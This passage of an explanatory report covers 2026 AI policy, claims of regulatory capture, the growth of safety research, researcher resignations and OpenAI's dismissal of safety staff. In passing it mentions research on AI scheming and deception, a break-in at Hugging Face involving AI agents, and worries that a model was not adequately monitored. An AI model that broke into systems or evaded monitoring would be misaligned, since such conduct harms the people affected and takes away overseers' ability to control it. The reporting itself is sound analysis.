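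Claims that coverage of an AI race with China changed policy deserve the same scepticism as claims about extinction coverage. Trump repealed Biden's order a week before cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek caused a panic on the American stock market, so the DeepSeek coverage cannot have caused the repeal. The Republicans had already promised it in their 2024 platform. As with Sanders and the pause, the coverage supported something the politicians already intended to do.

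The same breakthrough can push policy in either direction. Mythos made Anthropic look like the leader of a valuable industry, but it also made the White House less willing to leave that industry alone. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought talks with China about safety were possible only because the United States was ahead. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, rejects a full stop partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. An extinction warning can strengthen the case for racing, since a government that believes AI could be that powerful may be more determined to control it before a rival does.

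### Whom the proposed rules would burden

David Sacks, the investor who has advised Trump on AI, thinks the September alarm served the companies that were asking for rules. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that Sacks had suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, reported that he also asked why companies that wanted to slow down needed Washington's permission. Asking who would bear the cost of each proposal makes it easier to judge the charge of regulatory capture.

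| Provision | Hardest on | Easiest on |
|---|---|---|
| Extra duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue (California and New York) | Companies just over the threshold | Start-ups, which are exempt from them |
| Mandatory tests for models above a computing threshold (Amodei, June) | A new company with a very large model and little revenue | Established labs that already have testing teams |
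| Government power to block or reverse a release (Amodei, June) | Developers of downloadable models, which nobody can recall | Companies that keep models on their own servers |
| A wait before a much stronger model helps build the next (Amodei, November) | The company in the lead | Companies close behind it |
| Federal rules that override state laws (OpenAI, June) | States that want stricter rules | Companies that sell nationwide |

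The revenue threshold exempts start-ups, but compliance could still hurt a mid-sized challenger. A hypothetical compliance cost of $10 million a year would be 2 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.02 percent for one earning $50 billion. A threshold based on computing power is harder on newcomers, because a company can train an enormous model with investors' money before it has many customers. Amodei has repeatedly argued for sparing smaller companies that are not at the frontier, according to Lawfare, but this would not help a small company trying to reach it.

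Federal override of state law fits Sacks's suspicion best. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's June proposal and found that the company had described the override in far more detail than how to measure danger or who would assess it. A law based on that proposal could cancel state rules long before a working replacement existed. Start-ups would gain as well as large companies, since their founders had also complained to Congress about hundreds of state AI bills. Amodei took the opposite position in November, writing that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling".

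Outside audits could also favour large firms. The Foundation for American Innovation likes the Frontier Act partly because licensed auditors could recruit engineers who used to work at major AI companies. These engineers would know what to look for, but they may hope to return to those companies, which would give them a reason to be lenient. Auditors have another reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them.

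Some critics think "capture" is the wrong word. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that the industry has no need to capture rules it originated. That argument fits Anthropic's leaked draft and OpenAI's framework better than the state laws, whose legislative sponsors included a man the industry spent $8 million trying to keep out of Congress. From the left, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects similarly that the man proposing to set the pace ran the company that was in the lead and was about to sell shares.

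Amodei's answer to Sacks is that a company can slow down only a little on its own. In the September essay he wrote that coordination between companies would be more effective, but that some forms are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law is the obvious difficulty, because rivals who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. He also presented the six-week delay as a real sacrifice when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

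Anthropic's conduct gives each man some support. It delayed a model without asking anyone's permission, as Sacks said a company could. But it made itself wait only 14 days while asking for a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Fear of being overtaken would explain the difference, but so would wanting the government to restrain its competitors.

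## How the coverage affects researchers' careers

AI safety research, which tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, has grown several times over since 2023, and coverage of extinction risk probably drew in some of the newcomers. Hiring and publication figures document the growth well, but much less is known about how coverage affects people already in the field, because most of the evidence comes from individual cases, many of which became famous because they were unusual.

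### Newcomers

The three leading machine-learning conferences accepted 101 papers on AI safety in 2023 and 744 in 2025. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 1.5 to 6.1 percent over that period. In 2026 it reached 8.3 percent at the two conferences whose papers were out by the summer. These counts come from a language model that sorted papers by title and abstract, so the distinction between safety and neighbouring subjects such as fairness is imprecise. The number of people working full-time on AI safety grew more slowly, from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, a little over half of them in technical research. Both totals are rough, and the later one leaves out many university researchers who don't describe their work as AI safety.

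Interest has grown faster than the number of jobs. Kidd (2025), in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*, reported that applications were rising by 70 percent a year at MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established safety researchers, and multiplying by 4.7 a year at BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses. Technical safety staff were increasing by about 21 percent a year. For the summer of 2026, MATS received 2,203 applications and made 126 offers, or 5.7 percent, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Many applicants were not close to getting a place, since only 804 got as far as applying to individual mentors, and the mentors put only 189 of those on their ranked lists. MATS says that 80 percent of its alumni from before 2025 work in AI safety or security, but it selects people who already want to work in the field.

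None of these figures can show an effect of the September 2026 coverage. MATS closed applications for its autumn programme on 7 June, before the break-in at Hugging Face, and researchers had submitted the 2026 conference papers even earlier.

The warnings of 2023 are a more plausible cause, but they came soon after ChatGPT, and the number of technical safety staff had been growing at roughly the same rate since 2010. A 2022 projection from earlier growth implied 484 technical staff by 2025, and the actual count was 620. The difference of 136 is a crude estimate of the combined effect of everything new, including ChatGPT, larger donations and the extinction warnings. Some of the 136 may be people the earlier list missed.

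Better models gave researchers something to study, which is a more likely explanation for most of the growth in safety papers than money from donors worried about extinction. Only 150 of 954 safety papers from 2026 had a traceable link to a safety organisation or one of its funders. The search probably missed some, but donors still can't explain most of the growth. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 28 percent were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which can fascinate researchers who never think about extinction.

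No survey seems to have asked newcomers to AI safety whether the news influenced them. Two of the most famous researchers to become worried about AI credit the models with changing their minds. Lichtenberg recounts that Geoffrey Hinton thought general AI was decades away until he changed his mind in 2023. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) writes that he spent years believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, until ChatGPT came out and he no longer could. MATS and BlueDot could learn more about other newcomers by asking applicants where they first heard of the field and by comparing weekly applications before and after 8 September.

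### Resigning in public

Four resignations by AI researchers show how differently such a step can work out.

| Researcher | What he left | What he warned about | What he did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | A post at Google, aged 75 | AI that people can't control | Gave talks and interviews |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Joint leadership of an OpenAI safety team | Products taking priority over safety | Joined Anthropic the same month |
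| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Leadership of an Anthropic safeguards team | Several connected crises, AI among them | Planned to study poetry |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | A pretraining job and all his Anthropic shares | AI that could kill everyone | Gave interviews and said he was leaving the industry |

Hinton was near the end of his career and said he left so he could talk freely. Leike made a more specific complaint, writing in a thread quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had struggled to get enough computing power. He went straight to a competitor, so he probably gave up less than someone who left the field, and his new employer gained from criticism of OpenAI.

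Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, called Sharma's farewell "painfully devoid of specifics" and noted that people sometimes use such resignations to promote themselves or a start-up they are about to launch. That suspicion is fair in general, but it is a poor fit for Sharma, an aspiring poet. It doesn't fit Coxon very well either, since he had decided to quit the industry altogether, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

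Staff at AI companies don't own their shares until the shares vest, which takes at least six months at Anthropic. Coxon left after four months and told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". How much he gave up is not public, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Anthropic was about to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Shares usually vest in instalments over several years, so staying two more months would probably have earned him only the first instalment. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he had also called irresponsible, and those would lose value if investors believed him.

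The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how a cost can make a message more believable. People who don't mean a statement may still make it if it is free, but most won't if it is expensive. Suppose one in 20 researchers who are frightened of AI would give up their shares to issue a warning, while one in 200 of those who aren't would do so for the fame. Someone who initially gave even odds that Coxon was sincere should now think sincerity ten times as likely as insincerity.

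But Coxon's sincerity shows only what he believes. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller sincerely expected the world to end that October, and left their crops in the fields. Suppose that 30 percent of researchers in Coxon's position would fear extinction if the danger were real, and that 20 percent would fear it even if it weren't, because they read the same essays and talk to the same colleagues. Learning for certain that one of them is afraid would then multiply the odds of danger by 30/20, or 1.5, and move a reader who started at 10 percent to about 14 percent. If Coxon had given up ten times as many shares, that reader should still stop at 14 percent, because they were already certain that he meant it. These numbers are invented, but whatever the numbers are, there is a limit to how far his sincerity should move a reader.

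Coxon asked other researchers at the labs whether they should put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan described this as a call to follow Coxon's lead, though researchers could call for different conditions without resigning. Nobody has published a count of those who left because of it.

Joe Benton's account shows fairly clearly that the coverage came too late to affect his choice of job but prompted him to argue in public that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety. Benton backed Coxon's story that week, and news reports described him as an Anthropic researcher, but he had left about two weeks before to join the independent evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says he had meant to write about the decision at some point, and that Coxon's resignation made him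 want to say more immediately.

Other people leave without a public statement. Landymore mentions Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher who left OpenAI after accusing it, in an internal message, of turning his team into a propaganda arm. Reporters learned of this message but presumably never see most others like it, so famous resignation posts are a poor guide to why people usually leave AI companies.

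### Confidentiality and the law

A confidentiality agreement covers information, such as how a model works or what it did in a test. A former employee can break a non-disparagement agreement just by criticizing the company, even over facts that are already public. AI companies have good reasons for confidentiality agreements, since a leak could help competitors or hackers, but non-disparagement agreements mostly protect a company's reputation.

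When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign the non-disparagement terms that Vox later exposed. He expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. Unlike Coxon's Anthropic shares, his had already vested. About a week after Vox's report, OpenAI started releasing former employees from the terms, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. This is one of the few cases where a news story clearly changed the conditions under which researchers can speak.

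California's law on frontier AI gives whistleblower protection only to staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify. The law also doesn't list independent evaluators such as METR among the people an employee may tell.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped with its investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, and the three published a four-page letter a week later, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

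OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It said the firings of the three researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, carried by ABC News as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose what any of the three had done.

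The three researchers gave different explanations for their firing. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the problem was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting and then failed to act on her request to remove that access. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their letter, the three also denied leaking to The Information concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. The Information had published an article on the subject in September.

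According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, at the time and co-wrote METR's report on the break-in. A company looking for leaks would be suspicious of staff who used self-deleting messages to talk to an outsider. But many people who care about security routinely use that setting, and Greenblatt was helping to investigate the incident. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company. If the messages are gone, it will be hard for either side to prove its case.

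In 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Outsiders can't tell a real leak from a pretext unless the company says what leaked, and it may have good reasons not to.

The dismissals could have silenced other staff even if OpenAI was right to make them. Employees who don't know which rule their colleagues broke can't easily tell which conversations are safe, so they may avoid all of them. In the letter, the three wrote that terminations "executed and communicated so abruptly" were chilling the company's open culture. They also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to justify giving outside evaluators less access.

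The evidence that this happened comes mainly from the three researchers, who had a grievance, and only a confidential survey of OpenAI's staff could confirm it. More than two dozen sources contributed to Axios' story in November, so people at the frontier companies were still talking to reporters. They did so anonymously, but staff with jobs and shares to lose had asked for anonymity long before October.

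The publicity brought the three some political support. On 29 October, Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, Constantin reported. They sent 11 sets of questions, including whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups, and asked for answers by 13 November. The Democrats were then in the minority, so they could not compel a reply.

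### Reputation

There is only anecdotal evidence on whether talking about extinction helps or hurts a researcher's career. The conference figures show that safety has become a respectable academic subject, but most of this work is only loosely related to extinction. Only 34 of the 2,328 papers were mainly about scheming and deception by AI systems, and eight were mainly about strategy and forecasting. An academic can build a career in AI safety without having to say publicly how likely they think extinction is.

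A few prominent people have spoken out without obvious harm to their careers, though a doctoral student who needs a reference can't conclude much from their cases. Hinton won a Nobel Prize the year after he left Google, although for research he had done decades earlier. Bengio reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to the work of LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build safer AI. Aschenbrenner wrote a widely read essay on superintelligence after his dismissal, and by 2025 he was running an investment fund with more than $1.5 billion.

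Inside the companies, the pressure probably depends on the employer. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff, unlike Anthropic's, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly described their fears of extinction while working for Anthropic, with no sign that the company punished them, and Anthropic's chief executive said he mostly agreed with Coxon. Nathan Lambert's remark about the "religious energy" at the labs suggests that in such a workplace it may be more awkward to say that the danger is small than to say it is large. But Lambert was describing the culture from outside, and nobody seems to have asked employees whether doubters keep quiet.

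Some of the best-known disputes that ended with researchers losing their jobs involved AI's present harms. Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a conflict over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while the company said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led its AI ethics team with Gebru, and accused Mitchell of moving confidential documents out of the company.

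People who become news also face personal attacks. Gizmodo called Coxon an "AI Doomlord", and David Sacks suggested that someone had orchestrated Coxon's resignation. Landymore told readers that a spiritual guru accused of sexually exploiting his followers had co-written the book in Sharma's footnote, though this has no bearing on whether Anthropic's safeguards work.

No one has measured how much abuse AI researchers receive, but in 2021 the journal Nature surveyed 321 scientists who had talked to the media about COVID-19, and 15 percent said they had received death threats. Scientists with bad experiences were probably more likely to respond, and the pandemic had disrupted nearly everyone's life, so the rate for AI researchers may be much lower. It could rise if AI becomes as divisive as the pandemic was.

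### Staying or leaving

Bengio addressed his letter of 8 October to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He told them that anyone who truly prioritises safety should leave the frontier companies. He thinks safety work there is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that a company must build self-improving AI before China or a less scrupulous competitor does, and he doesn't expect enough regulation in time.

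This appeal drew directly on press coverage. Bengio quotes a Time interview in which Coxon described colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible. Bengio also has an interest in the appeal's success, since he writes that LawZero and similar organisations need "people like you".

People who defend staying at AI companies usually reply that the companies will build the models anyway. They argue that if the careful employees leave, less careful ones will make the decisions, and nobody inside the company will object before a dangerous release. Bengio concedes part of this argument, saying that insiders have vastly more information and resources than the public.

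The two sides differ mainly in what they assume about influence. Staying makes sense if executives listen to safety staff at least sometimes and a replacement would be worse. Leaving makes sense if the company would struggle to replace the person, or if a public resignation would sway voters and governments more than an internal objection would sway an executive.

These assumptions are more plausible for some jobs than for others. Coxon's pretraining research helped make models more capable, so if Anthropic slowed down a little without him, that was what he wanted. Someone who monitors models for deception has a harder choice, because the company might release the same model with less monitoring after they left. The MATS figures suggest that a company could fill a junior safety post fairly easily. If so, one junior departure would do little damage to the company's safety work, but it would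 also put little pressure on the company. Few of the MATS applicants could replace someone who had led a team.

OpenAI's history supports both sides. The company broke up Leike's team after he and Ilya Sutskever left in 2024, which suggests that resignations can weaken safety work. But according to a Financial Times report cited by the business site CTech, OpenAI also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the risks of its models, in 2026, days after disclosing the break-in at Hugging Face. Having people inside the company did not save that team. The House Democrats' letter, citing The New York Times, says that two employees had warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

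News stories about ignored warnings may make insiders look less influential than they are. Reporters eventually hear about a warning that executives ignored if something goes wrong, but there may be no incident to report when executives act on one.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that complaints carry more weight when the people making them could credibly leave. He added that those who care most about quality are often the first to go, so the organisation loses its most useful critics. On this view, a collective threat to resign might achieve more than a lone resignation or a lone objection. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless the board brought back Altman, and the board gave in within days. However, Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so the threat was credible and they risked little by making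 it. Staff at the frontier companies have not made a comparable threat over safety.

Benton's move to METR is a compromise, since an outside evaluator can criticise companies without working for one. But METR could examine the Hugging Face agents only because OpenAI invited it to. It also relied on Korbak, a technical contact at OpenAI, whom the company dismissed about a month after the report came out.
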